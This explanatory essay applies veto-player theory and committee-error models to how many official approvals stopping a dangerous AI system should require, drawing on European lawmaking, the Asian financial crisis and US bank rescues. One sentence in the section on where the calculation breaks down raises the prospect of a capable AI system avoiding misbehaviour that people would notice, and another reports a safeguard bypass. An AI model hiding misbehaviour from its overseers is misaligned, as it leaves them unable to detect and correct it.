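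This also explains why legislators sometimes accept a plan they have already rejected. Alesina and Drazen point out that France's successful stabilisation of 1926 closely resembled a programme from 1924. By 1926, one side had lost the ability or the will to hold out.

In this model, two veto players are enough to cause a long delay, so removing a few of eight required consents may not make a process much faster. It matters more whether the people with vetoes suffer from waiting. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, observe that arrangements that soften inflation's effects, such as linking wages to prices, can prolong the conflict. In AI governance, the harm from delay may fall mostly on patients, job applicants or the victims of a hack, who have no veto, so the groups with vetoes could wait without suffering much themselves.

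Alesina and colleagues tested the model on a large sample of countries. Governments were more likely to bring deficits or inflation under control during a crisis, soon after an election, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. International Monetary Fund programmes had a weak effect at best. They warn that cause and effect are hard to separate, partly because a country without a crisis has nothing to stabilise. They also say that being able to act quickly doesn't make a government better overall, because a strong executive may end the delay by making its opponents pay for nearly everything.

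### Tests on European laws

*Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis, 1999), the best-known test of the theory, counted significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen Western European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer of them. Governments that lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors passed more.

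There were only 75 significant laws, however, and Ganghof found that the result depends heavily on four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of these were in office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws. Without the four, the relationship is no longer statistically significant. Even with them, the effect is modest. The most divided government passed about one fewer labour law than a single-party government.

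A much larger test produced a more complicated answer. In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) collected about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax reforms from 13 countries between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. They read more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, which informs businesses about policy changes, and checked them against OECD economic surveys. They compared the number of reforms in each country and year with the state of the economy and the positions of the governing parties.

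The theory failed in its pure form because, across all governments, the distance between the most extreme governing parties had practically no effect on the number of reforms. Economic crises had a strong effect, and governments passed about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank. They also passed more reforms when their positions were further from their predecessors'.

But the theory did well for governments in which every party is necessary for a parliamentary majority. In these governments, the predicted number of reforms fell from around 21 a year to 14 as the distance between the parties grew from its lowest to its highest level. Angelova and colleagues suggest that a governing party is not always a veto player. Some coalitions include parties that the government could do without, and minority governments depend on parties outside the cabinet. Distance between parties seems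 to matter when each of them can block a law, as we should expect from the theory.

Tsebelis anticipated part of this problem. He counts every governing party as a veto player, even one whose votes the prime minister doesn't need, because ignoring a coalition partner still hurts the prime minister politically. The larger dataset gives little support to that choice.

In Angelova and colleagues' count, a change to the waiting period for unemployment benefit could be one reform, and so could something much bigger. The annual totals also don't show how long any particular measure took. They are decent evidence that crises lead to more policy changes, but weak evidence about decisions that officials must make within a day.

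Tsebelis expects many veto players to preserve whatever already exists, good or bad, and cites Daniel Treisman's study of inflation in 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s. Among federal countries, which tend to have more veto players, inflation stayed low in rich ones and high in developing ones. Some economists had argued instead that many veto players cause high inflation and deficits because nobody takes responsibility for the total. Switzerland is a particularly hard case for that view because it has many veto players and low deficits.

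### Who counts, and what do they want?

When a prediction fails, researchers can easily make the theory fit by changing who they count as a veto player. In Ganghof's example from British pension reform, the government was supposed to be a single powerful veto player, but it made significant concessions to its opponents. One researcher then made the theory fit by dividing the executive into several players. The ministers may really have disagreed, but they may instead have all come to expect higher costs from the reform. Researchers can attribute almost any delay to a veto unless they decide who counts as a veto player before they look at the result.

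Because political parties choose constitutional judges, Tsebelis expects other veto players to absorb most of them, meaning that the judges add no further constraint on policy change. Ganghof replies that parties and judges may share a goal and still disagree about policy. German politicians and judges both believed in taxing different kinds of income equally, but politicians also had to worry about budgets, elections and efficiency, so they nearly always preferred exceptions to equal taxation. The Constitutional Court did not share that preference and became a crucial veto player on tax.

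Preferences are even harder to establish, since researchers usually have to infer them from the behaviour they want to explain. Tsebelis relied mostly on experts' ratings of parties from left to right, which only crudely indicate what a party wants from a particular labour law. Such ratings would be a worse guide for AI, where politicians who agree about taxes can disagree completely about superintelligence. If a prediction failed, a defender of the theory could always blame the ratings. Ganghof therefore suggests treating the theory as a coherent framework for thinking about institutions rather than as a claim such tests can prove or refute.

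A shock may also change what the players want. After the United States cut tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts too. Tsebelis argued that single-party governments could adapt easily, but Ganghof asks why these parties wanted to cut taxes on high incomes. Their finance ministers had probably changed their minds about what high rates would do. In the worked example, an alarming incident might persuade the player at 1 to move to 4. The winset would then grow from 0–2 to 0–6 with the same number of veto players.

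Politicians sometimes reject a law that they prefer to the status quo because their opponents would get the credit. Ganghof describes this with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the furthest an acceptable law may be from a player's ideal point, divided by the distance from that point to the status quo. Tsebelis assumes a ratio of 1. If the status quo is at 0, a player whose ideal point is 3 would then accept anything from 0 to 6. With a ratio of 0.6, the same player would accept only outcomes between 1.2 and 4.8. Before an election, an opposition party might have a low ratio even on a subject where it largely agrees with the government.

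Bargaining can also make policy easier to change. Tsebelis assumes that players don't make side payments and care equally about every issue. In practice, a legislator who cares little about AI may support a safety bill in return for a new bridge. Ganghof points out that even many veto players could easily agree if they cared about different issues.

### Can a government be both stable and adaptable?

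Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, dispute the idea that a government must choose between keeping its promises and adapting to new conditions. They regard Chile as better than Argentina at both. When they compared a larger group of countries, allowing for income, region and legal tradition, they didn't find that either more stable countries or countries with more veto players were less adaptable.

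On this account, a party that expects to lose power may try to make its policies permanent, for example by writing them into the constitution or an international agreement. When there are more positions with a say in policy, each party has a better chance of holding one in the future. It therefore has less reason to lock in its policies, and later governments can adjust them when conditions change. Parties that expect to deal with each other for many years may also cooperate, because those that cheat would lose their partners' help later.

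The cross-country evidence is preliminary, as Tommasi and colleagues say, and indices of adaptability are bound to be rough. But the argument is a good reason not to assume that removing a veto from AI lawmaking always makes the law easier to update. A narrow majority that passes an AI law alone might fill it with detailed rules that are hard to repeal because it expects to lose the next election.

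The argument is less relevant to a stop order. Repeated bargaining can help people revise safety standards every year, but a minister with six hours to contain a runaway system has little time to build trust.

### The vetoes facing a US AI law in 2026

Between them, the House, the Senate and the president confront a federal AI law with at least six veto points.

| Stage | Who can stop the bill | Way round |
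|---|---|---|
| House committee | A majority of the committee, or a chair who never schedules a vote | Party leaders can bypass the committee, or 218 members can force a vote |
| House vote | A majority of those voting | None |
| Senate committee | A majority of the committee, or its chair | Party leaders can take the bill straight to the full Senate |
| Senate vote to end debate | 41 of the 100 senators | None for an ordinary bill |
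| Senate final vote | A majority of those voting | None |
| President's signature | The president | Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto |

If the House and Senate pass different versions, both must then approve the same text. A court might later strike down part of the law.

Counting six vetoes is a misleading measure of the difficulty, because some of them could add little to the others. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers for most of 2026, so on an issue that divided the parties neatly, the House and the president would have added little to the Senate majority's objections. The vote to end debate would still have been a separate obstacle, because it requires 60 votes and Republicans, with 53 senators for most of the year, needed at least seven more. Tsebelis argues that this rule builds divided government into American institutions, even when one party controls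 the presidency and both chambers.

However, AI does not divide the parties neatly. In September 2026, Republican John Kennedy was preparing a Senate bill to make developers build in a shutdown mechanism, and independent Bernie Sanders had one to ban artificial superintelligence. Josh Hawley, another Republican, had introduced a bipartisan bill on national security, civil liberties and labour protections. According to Stanciuc's *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (2026), senators in both parties expected none of the bills to advance.

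Abolishing the 60-vote rule might not have made AI regulation much easier to pass. On a single scale from no regulation to strict regulation, the veto player closest to no regulation sets the limit on what can pass. The White House prefers voluntary cooperation with AI companies, so the president may well be that player. If so, the president would probably veto a bill that could win 51 votes but not 60, and Congress would need even larger majorities to override the veto.

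The companies' views matter less than one might expect, because executives have no vote in Congress. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had just said that the industry should slow down, and Elon Musk supported them. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never seen an industry ask for regulation. Executives can stop lobbying against a bill, which may change some legislators' minds, but they can't give the consent it still needs from veto players.

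Democratic senator Mark Warner's description of Congress fits the worked example rather well: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier was evidently not such a moment. Perhaps at least one veto player could still tolerate the result of doing nothing. Or perhaps the players could already have agreed on some law but were waiting for a better deal.

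A bill that every veto player would accept can still fail because the Senate never gives it floor time. Neither Tsebelis's theory nor the war of attrition covers this. Republican senator Rick Scott asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing the unfinished business ahead of it, including election security and the budget.

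## How can the affordable number of vetoes be worked out?

Tsebelis's theory predicts what a given set of veto players can agree to change, but not how many a government should have. Economists have approached the second question by looking for the number of required consents that minimizes the combined cost of bad decisions and of preventing them.

### The costs of being outvoted and of reaching agreement

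In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) imagine someone choosing a decision rule without knowing what the group will later decide. This person faces two kinds of costs. External costs are the losses people suffer from others' decisions without having agreed to them. They are highest if any member can act for the whole group, and they fall to zero if everyone must agree, because people won't consent to their own losses. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, and they rise with each additional person who must consent.

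Suppose a council of five is choosing how many members must consent to a decision. For one to five consents, the external costs are 40, 20, 10, 4 and 0, and the decision costs are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 40. The totals are 41, 23, 17, 19 and 40, so the council should require three consents, which has the lowest total.

The fifth consent is by far the hardest to get in this example, as Buchanan and Tullock would expect. If only three of the five must agree and one asks for too much, the others can turn to someone else. They can't do that when all five must agree, because each then has a monopoly on something the others need, and the most stubborn member gets the best terms. Buchanan and Tullock conclude in the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, that a rational person would always support unanimity if reaching agreement took almost no time or effort. Their case for fewer vetoes therefore depends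 on how hard it is to get people to agree.

They see nothing special about majority rule and expect people to want different rules for different decisions. A homeowner may want something close to a veto over decisions that could take away property rights, but accept a much less demanding rule for mosquito control. By the same reasoning, a permanent ban on an AI product should need more consents than an overnight pause. A rule can also require so many consents that collective action isn't worth the trouble. If ministers needed a week of bargaining to shut down a system, a government might lose little by leaving the decision to the developer.

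The theory fits AI incidents imperfectly. Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choosing the rule can't predict which side they will be on later, so they are willing to agree on a rule that works well for everyone. But an AI developer can be fairly confident that it will receive stop orders and never issue one. Decision costs are also more serious in an incident, because the system keeps doing damage while officials bargain.

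### All must approve, or any one may

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, examine how an organisation's structure combines the mistakes of the people in it. They compare a hierarchy, in which a proposal needs everyone's approval, with a polyarchy, in which any one person's approval is enough. Their proposals are business projects, but the comparison also applies to stop orders, where rejecting a good proposal is a missed stop and accepting a bad one is a wrongful stop.

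Let *p*₁ be the chance that a reviewer approves a justified stop, *p*₂ the chance that the reviewer approves an unjustified one, and *n* the number of reviewers. If they judge independently, the chances of error are:

| Error | All must approve | Any one may approve |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stop, if the danger is real | 1 − *p*₁ⁿ | (1 − *p*₁)ⁿ |
| Wrongful stop, if the alarm is false | *p*₂ⁿ | 1 − (1 − *p*₂)ⁿ |

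Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of justified stops and 30% of unjustified ones. If both must approve a stop, each has a veto, and they miss 19% of real dangers and wrongly stop 9% of harmless systems. Without the vetoes, either reviewer can approve a stop alone, and they miss only 1% of real dangers but wrongly stop 51% of harmless systems.

An escalator's stop button is a polyarchy, since anyone nearby may press it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, in which a man fell and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but none pressed the button, and he died ten days later. The formula assumes that everyone with authority makes a decision, so with that many people able to act, it would put the chance of a missed stop near zero. A government that lets any of ten officials stop an AI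 system should probably still name one to be on duty.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to show the method. One alarm in five is real. Each reviewer approves a justified stop with probability 0.9 and an unjustified one with probability 0.3, and every reviewer must approve. A missed stop costs 100, and each reviewer adds a delay cost of 5 to every real alarm. If a wrongful stop costs *W*, the expected loss per alarm with *n* reviewers is

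*0.2 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) × 100 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ × W + 0.2 × 5 × n*

The three terms are the losses from missed stops, wrongful stops and delay. With one reviewer and a loss of 10 for each wrongful stop, they are 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0, a total of 5.4.

| Reviewers | Missed stops | Delay | Wrongful stops, if each costs 10 | Total | Wrongful stops, if each costs 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | **8.0** | 40.0 | **40.0** |
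| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | **5.4** | 12.0 | **15.0** |
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | **6.5** | 3.6 | **9.4** |
| 3 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 | **8.6** | 1.1 | **9.5** |

One reviewer is best if a wrongful stop causes a loss of 10, and two are best if the loss is 50. Ignoring every alarm would cause a loss of 20, so when wrongful stops do a lot of harm, stopping at every alarm is worse than never stopping.

If delay caused no loss and each wrongful stop counted as a loss of 50, the total losses for one to four reviewers would be 14.0, 7.4, 6.5 and 7.2. Three reviewers would be best, so delay lowers the best number of vetoes by one. A fourth reviewer would do harm even if the review were instantaneous, because it would add about 1.5 in losses from missed stops and prevent only about 0.8 in losses from wrongful stops.

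Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derive the best number of levels in a hierarchy directly. If reviewing costs nothing, it is

*n = ln(β × ln p₂ ÷ ln p₁) ÷ ln(p₁ ÷ p₂)*

Here *β* is the expected loss from stopping harmless systems divided by the expected loss from ignoring dangerous ones. If the loss from a wrongful stop is 50, *β* is (0.8 × 50) ÷ (0.2 × 100) = 2 and *n* is about 2.8, which agrees with the answer of three. Because these reviewers are three times as likely to approve a justified stop as an unjustified one, *β* has to triple before another reviewer is worth adding.

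The gap between 9.4 and 9.5 is too small to support a strong conclusion. The example counts every reviewer's delay, but in a real hierarchy the second reviewer doesn't look at a file that the first has refused. Counting only the delays from reviews that take place gives 9.3 for two reviewers and 9.2 for three.

### The time limit

A delay cost of 5 per reviewer makes sense while damage grows steadily. It makes no sense once the harm is irreversible, because an approval that arrives after that point is useless. The number of approvals that officials can obtain one after another is at most

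*(time until harm is irreversible − detection time − execution time) ÷ time per approval*

rounded down to a whole number. Suppose harm becomes irreversible after 72 hours, detection takes 24, carrying out the shutdown takes 12 and each approval takes 12. The limit is (72 − 24 − 12) ÷ 12 = 3.

This is a maximum, so having time for a third reviewer is no reason to add one if the cost calculation favours two. Detecting the problem 12 hours sooner or shutting the system down 12 hours faster would each allow one more approval. Officials should use pessimistic time estimates, because incidents also happen at weekends. If an approval takes 20 hours on a Sunday, the limit falls from three to one. Removing vetoes can't help when the result is negative, as it would have been for the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI noticed only after it was over.

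A temporary rule might have to take effect within 60 days. If officials need 10 days to identify the problem, companies need 20 to comply and each approval takes 6, there is time for five approvals. Permanent laws seldom have such a firm deadline, so the harm from delay usually matters more for them than the maximum number of approvals.

### Reviewers who share the same evidence

The worked example assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If the second reviewer instead reads the same briefing as the first and always reaches the same conclusion, the second review adds delay without catching any mistakes. With wrongful stops at 50, the total loss is then 16.0, compared with 15.0 for one reviewer and 9.4 for two independent reviewers.

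Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for panels that average their members' scores. If the correlation between *k* members' biases is *ρ*, they remove bias about as well as

*k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]*

independent members. Twelve people trained so similarly that *ρ* is 0.9 do the work of about 1.1. They still average out their random errors, so the panel may grow more confident while staying almost as biased as one person.

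Shared errors cause a similar problem when everyone must approve as when scores are averaged. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) adds correlated errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model. As the correlation rises, a unanimity rule lets through more bad proposals, and near-perfect correlation makes any panel behave like a single reviewer.

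This matters if governments use AI systems as quick reviewers. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Asking the same model several times was almost useless, because its errors were nearly identical each time. Different models also shared many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5% of the items. Using more accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their mistakes are more similar.

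A second reviewer is therefore more useful if they examine different evidence from the first. If the first official relies on the developer's logs, the second could check records from the victims or the cloud provider. Getting those records may take longer, which uses up some of the time limit.

### Reviewing at the same time

Reviewers can work at the same time instead of one after another. Sah and Stiglitz find that a committee, whose members all evaluate a proposal at once, loses the least to delay, while a hierarchy loses the most. But a committee takes more effort because every member reads every proposal, including those that the first reviewer in a hierarchy would have rejected.

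If reviewers work in parallel, the example needs only one delay cost of 5 per real alarm, however many there are. Three reviewers could then follow any of these rules:

| Approvals needed from three reviewers | Expected loss, wrongful stop costs 10 | Expected loss, wrongful stop costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 6.3 | 27.3 |
| Any two | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| All three | 6.6 | 7.5 |

When wrongful stops do little harm, requiring approval from any two of three reviewers gives a loss of 3.3, compared with 5.4 for a single reviewer. No individual has a veto under this rule, but more people examine the evidence. When wrongful stops do a lot of harm, unanimity is still best, and having the reviewers work in parallel makes a third veto acceptable.

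The choice of voting rule can matter more than knowing precisely how errors are correlated. Li and Hai compared majority voting with a threshold based on how serious each type of error is. That threshold lowered the average loss on their scale from 60.3 to 52.5, and accounting for correlation between errors lowered it only a little further, to 50.8.

Parallel review takes as long as the slowest required reviewer, but under a two-of-three rule, two reviewers can decide without a minister who is on a plane. Discussion also takes time. Sah and Stiglitz point out that five members who each need ten minutes to address the whole committee finish in 50 minutes, but if they have to talk in pairs, it takes 200.

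### Reversible orders

An order that officials can easily cancel needs fewer approvals, because a wrongful stop does less harm. British trains use a version of this rule. According to Perez, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, where stopping could trap people in a tunnel, the alarm goes to the driver, who decides where to stop and so becomes an additional veto player.

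Switching something back on doesn't always undo the harm caused by switching it off. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Abruptly stopping an AI system that hospitals depend on might also cause harm, so the calculation should treat a pause as low in harm only if the system's users have something to fall back on.

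A case from June 2026 is harder to classify. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing national security and a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages by 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass, which it said was narrow and already known. An interruption of less than three weeks does limited harm compared with a permanent ban, though a narrower order might have avoided much of that harm.

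### Silence and later review

A reviewer's silence has to count as either a veto or consent. Suppose each of two reviewers is unreachable one time in five. If the loss from a wrongful stop is set at 10, the expected loss is 12.1 when silence blocks the order and 6.6 when it counts as consent. If the loss from a wrongful stop is set at 50, the figures are much closer, at 13.9 and 12.8. Counting silence as consent also limits how long each approval can take, so an official can calculate the time limit in advance. But someone could abuse this rule by sending a request at 3 a.m., when reviewers are likely to be asleep.

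Reviewing a decision after it takes effect removes the delay altogether. Many American regulators can issue stop orders without a judge's approval, and courts review them afterwards. Perez gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which was grounded in March 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration banned flights with immediate effect within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020 but required corrective work on each aircraft before it flew again. The agency needed much less evidence to stop flights than to resume them, which suits aircraft because they are safe while parked.

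In the worked example, suppose one reviewer approves the order beforehand and another checks it the next day. A wrongful stop that lasts a day counts as a loss of 10, and one that the second reviewer fails to cancel counts as 50. The expected loss is 10.1, slightly worse than the 9.4 for two prior approvals, because even a short wrongful stop does some harm. If the incident moves faster, so that each prior review causes a loss of 10 instead of 5, later review becomes the better choice, with an expected loss of 11.1 against 11.4. The calculation includes the chance that the second reviewer wrongly releases a dangerous system.

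### Where the calculation breaks down

Sah and Stiglitz assume that an organisation knows how often proposals are good and how often its reviewers judge them correctly, but a government dealing with AI incidents knows neither. If one alarm in two were real and a wrongful stop caused a loss of 10, the best number of reviewers would be zero. It would be one if one alarm in five were real, and two if one in twenty were.

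Incident records suggest that missed stops are common, but a database of harms can't show how often officials would have stopped something harmless. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 cases from a public database of AI harms, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases retained. Drills with known answers would measure reviewers better, though the reviewers may do poorly. Arbuzov recounts that NeurIPS, an AI conference, twice gave the same papers to two separate committees, and one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

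Reviewers may also have their own aims. Sah and Stiglitz show that reviewers who share a goal have no reason to vote against their own judgement, provided each approves most justified proposals and rejects most unjustified ones. But a trade minister and a security minister may not share a goal, and a company may have influence over either. If each of three reviewers has an independent 10% chance of being controlled by a developer, there is a 27% chance that at least one will block any order against that developer. A rival company that wanted the developer shut down would need to control all three, which has a 0.1% chance at the same odds.

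*A capture theory of committees* (2018) argues that enlarging a panel can be worthwhile even if the extra members know nothing new, because they make a decision more expensive to buy. An earlier working paper adds that keeping the members' names secret may help. The argument for larger panels works when an outsider trying to buy the decision needs everyone's approval, for instance to release a model or restart one after an incident. But if the outsider only wants to prevent a stop, one veto is enough, so each additional veto holder is another person it could bribe.

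Some harms have no agreed price. Regulators of financial crime face the same problem, and *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) deals with it by reporting results at two different cost ratios, since the true ones are rarely observable. Officials can go a step further and work out where the answer changes. With the original figures and sequential review, only the ratio between the two harms matters, as long as the delay cost stays at 5% of the cost of a missed stop:

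| How many times worse a missed stop is than a wrongful one | Best number of reviewers |
|---|---|
| More than about 19 | 0 |
| About 6 to 19 | 1 |
| About 2 to 6 | 2 |
| About 0.6 to 2 | 3 |

Ministers may agree that failing to prevent the theft of a medical database is about ten times as bad as a needless shutdown, even if they can't put a price on the stolen database. They can use that ratio alone to set the number of reviewers at one.

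Rare catastrophes are more difficult because even the rough size of the ratio is in dispute. Suppose only one alarm in a thousand is real, a wrongful stop causes a loss of 50 and the other figures stay the same. If a missed stop causes a loss of 100,000, two reviewers are best. If the loss is a million, officials should stop at every alarm without consulting anyone. Nobody has the data to choose between these two figures, and a record with few warnings wouldn't settle the matter. Perez warns that a more capable system may avoid the kinds of misbehaviour that people would notice, so warnings could become rarer without the danger falling. The time limit can be worked out without putting a figure on catastrophe, but someone still has to estimate when the harm would become irreversible.

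## What do financial crises show about vetoes and delay?

Governments have very little experience of stopping dangerous AI systems, but they have often had only days to stop a financial panic. The votes, dates and losses are on record, so researchers can compare governments that needed many approvals to act with governments that needed few.

### Four countries in the Asian crisis

On 2 July 1997 Thailand's central bank, which had almost exhausted its reserves defending the baht, let the currency fall. The panic soon spread to the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia. *Institutions and Investors* (MacIntyre 2001) compares the number of veto players in each of these countries to explain why investment fell much further in some than in others.

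| Country | Veto players | How the government responded | Fall in investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | At least 6: the parties in the coalition | Announced reforms that it could not carry out | Severe |
| Philippines | 3: the president, the House and the Senate | Adjusted fairly steadily, with some delays | Smallest of the four |
| Malaysia | 1: the leadership of the ruling party | Reversed its policies several times | Severe |
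| Indonesia | 1: President Suharto | Reversed its policies even more sharply | Largest of the four |

Thailand's trouble began before the baht fell. On 3 March the finance minister and the central bank governor gave ten weak finance companies 60 days to raise more capital. Senior members of the government with interests in some of these companies blocked the plan. On 27 June a new finance minister suspended sixteen companies and gave them 30 days to arrange mergers, but the second-largest party in the coalition stopped that too. The central bank kept the companies alive with emergency loans, which reached 430 billion baht by late July, or about 10% of Thailand's GDP. The government suspended another 42 companies in August, then extended the deadline in October without setting a new date. The prime minister announced his resignation on 3 November, eight months after the first plan.

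Indonesia had the opposite problem, because Suharto could approve anything alone. At first investors admired the result. Within weeks of the baht's fall, the government had floated its currency, raised interest rates and postponed several expensive infrastructure projects. By the end of October it had a rescue agreement with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and it closed sixteen banks almost immediately. Suharto then authorised fifteen of the projects that the government had postponed or put under review. His second son, who had lost a bank in the closures, announced that he had taken over another. The central bank began lending enormous sums to the surviving banks, one of which borrowed more than five times its own capital. The economy shrank by 13% in 1998.

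In Malaysia the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, wanted to keep spending and restrict foreign speculators, while the finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, wanted to cut spending and raise interest rates. Anwar won cabinet approval for an 18% budget cut in December 1997. By spring 1998 the two were carrying out separate policies, and that summer Mahathir reversed Anwar's policy and then had him arrested. One businessman complained of "a lot of risk that's not quantifiable because of the flip-flops."

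The Philippines did best, although it was not especially quick. The banks that failed there held only about 0.25% of deposits. Congress repeatedly missed deadlines for an income tax reform that the IMF wanted, and passed it in December, five months after the peso fell. The Supreme Court struck down a law deregulating the oil industry, so Congress had to pass a replacement. The fastest measures were the ones that needed no vote in Congress. The central bank could tighten banking rules, and President Ramos could order a 25% cut in departments' non-staff spending.

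### The U-shaped hypothesis

MacIntyre concludes that the risk government policy creates for investors follows a U-shaped curve as the number of veto players increases. A government with only one veto player can act immediately, but it can break its promises just as fast, so investors have no reason to believe them. A second or third veto player makes promises more credible. Beyond some point, which MacIntyre does not specify exactly, further veto players mainly prevent the government from doing what it has announced.

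The Philippines did well even though it had the worst credit rating of the four countries beforehand. In September 1996 the magazine *Euromoney* scored it 62 out of 100, while Malaysia had the best score at 80. However, the Philippines had built up less short-term foreign debt than Thailand, which MacIntyre acknowledges may have helped.

Four cases are too few to establish a curve, and the counts of veto players depend on judgement. Thailand's parties had few ideological differences, so they might count as little more than one veto player under Tsebelis's absorption rule. MacIntyre counts them all because they were competing for money rather than over policy, and each had to stay separate from the others to bargain for a share. This is a sensible reading of Thai politics, but it relies on the kind of discretion Ganghof warned about. Malaysia poses a different problem, because much of its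 instability came from a rivalry inside its single veto player.

A broader test supports the idea. In a large sample of emerging economies, Angkinand Prabha and Willett (2008), in *Political influences on the costs of banking crises in emerging market economies*, found that countries with few or many veto players tended to lose more economic output in banking crises than those in between. This is a correlation, and countries with a single veto player are often authoritarian, which could affect losses in other ways. MacIntyre expects the curve to matter less in rich democracies, because most of them are near the middle and have independent courts and central banks.

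Keefer suggests that the delay caused by a second veto player in a banking crisis may have offsetting benefits, because checks and balances can deter favours to special interests. In Thailand, however, coalition members used their vetoes to protect failing companies. But Indonesia's banks benefited greatly from a president whom nobody could block, so removing Thailand's vetoes would not necessarily have saved money.

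At the low end of the curve, where there are few veto points, policy can change too often. The calculation of errors and delay misses this problem because it considers one alarm at a time. Suppose a minister could restrict AI systems without anyone else's approval, and did so in March, relented in May and tried something different in July. Each decision might be defensible, but a hospital would struggle to plan around them. The risk is greater for temporary rules, which companies have to build into their products, than for a single stop order that lasts a weekend.

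### The American bank rescue of 2008

In September 2008 the Bush administration and Democratic leaders in Congress agreed on a bill to spend up to $700 billion stabilising the financial system. The bill needed the approval of the House, the Senate and the president.

| Date | Chamber | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | House | 205 | 228 |
| 1 October | Senate | 74 | 25 |
| 3 October | House | 263 | 171 |

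Few people expected the House to reject the bailout bill. The Dow Jones index closed down 777.68 points that day, then its largest one-day points loss, and the broader S&P 500 fell by 8.79%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008). Four days later, 58 more members voted in favour than in the first vote.

The fall in share prices shows how alarmed investors were, but it is a poor measure of the harm done by the four-day delay. Prices can recover, and some of the fall may have reflected bad news that the bill could not have changed. The Dow also fell after the bill passed, from a gain of more than 200 points when the House voted on 3 October to a loss an hour later, ABC30 reported. The harm from the delay would be the loans that banks refused and the firms that failed because the law came on Friday instead of Monday. That harm may have been small, because the Treasury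 would have needed time to start spending the money in any case.

During the extra bargaining, the Senate used an old, stalled bill as a vehicle for the rescue and attached two sets of tax measures. The text grew from 110 pages to about 450, and the additions cost about $110 billion over ten years, according to Congressional Budget Office figures cited in Miller (2013). ThinkAdvisor's *House Passes Rescue Plan* (2008) lists among the changes an increase in the deposit insurance limit to $250,000, which gave depositors less reason to withdraw their money. It also lists extensions of expiring business and energy tax provisions, which had little to do with the bank panic.

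The tax provisions may have won votes, or the market crash may have frightened members into switching. The second explanation is consistent with Tsebelis's theory, because the crash made the result of doing nothing look much worse. Both happened between the two House votes, so we can't separate their effects using the totals alone.

While Congress was bargaining, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, used a power it already had under an exception in a 1991 law. Wachovia, the fourth-largest American bank, was about to fail, and the FDIC agreed to guarantee part of $312 billion of its assets so that Citigroup would buy it. By 3 October, a better offer from Wells Fargo, which needed no public help, had replaced that deal. The same exception became much better known fifteen years later.

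### Three consents in one weekend

On Friday 10 March 2023, California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth-largest US bank, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. About 88% of its deposits were above the insured limit. The FDIC must normally choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank, which can leave uninsured depositors with losses. Officials feared that such losses would start runs at other banks.

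The systemic risk exception lets the FDIC depart from the cheapest method if three bodies agree. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend it in writing. The Treasury Secretary must then determine that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the FDIC's action would prevent or reduce the harm. The Secretary must consult the President, who has no formal veto but can dismiss the Secretary, so the Secretary is unlikely to defy the President.

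By Sunday evening both boards had voted unanimously and the Secretary had approved the exception. The decision also covered a second bank, Signature, which New York's regulator had closed by then. The process took roughly two days, according to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

The 2008 bill also needed three consents, so the number of veto players can't explain why the 2023 decision was so much faster. In 2008 Congress had to decide whether there was an emergency, what to do about it, how much to spend and who would be in charge. In 2023 the law already specified who had to agree, what they had to find and what the FDIC could do next. The three bodies only had to decide whether the facts met the test, and they could not attach other measures, such as tax breaks, to their decision.

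The comparison is imperfect. The 2008 bill involved far more money, and House members faced an election a month later. The 2023 officials also probably had more similar views than several hundred legislators did.

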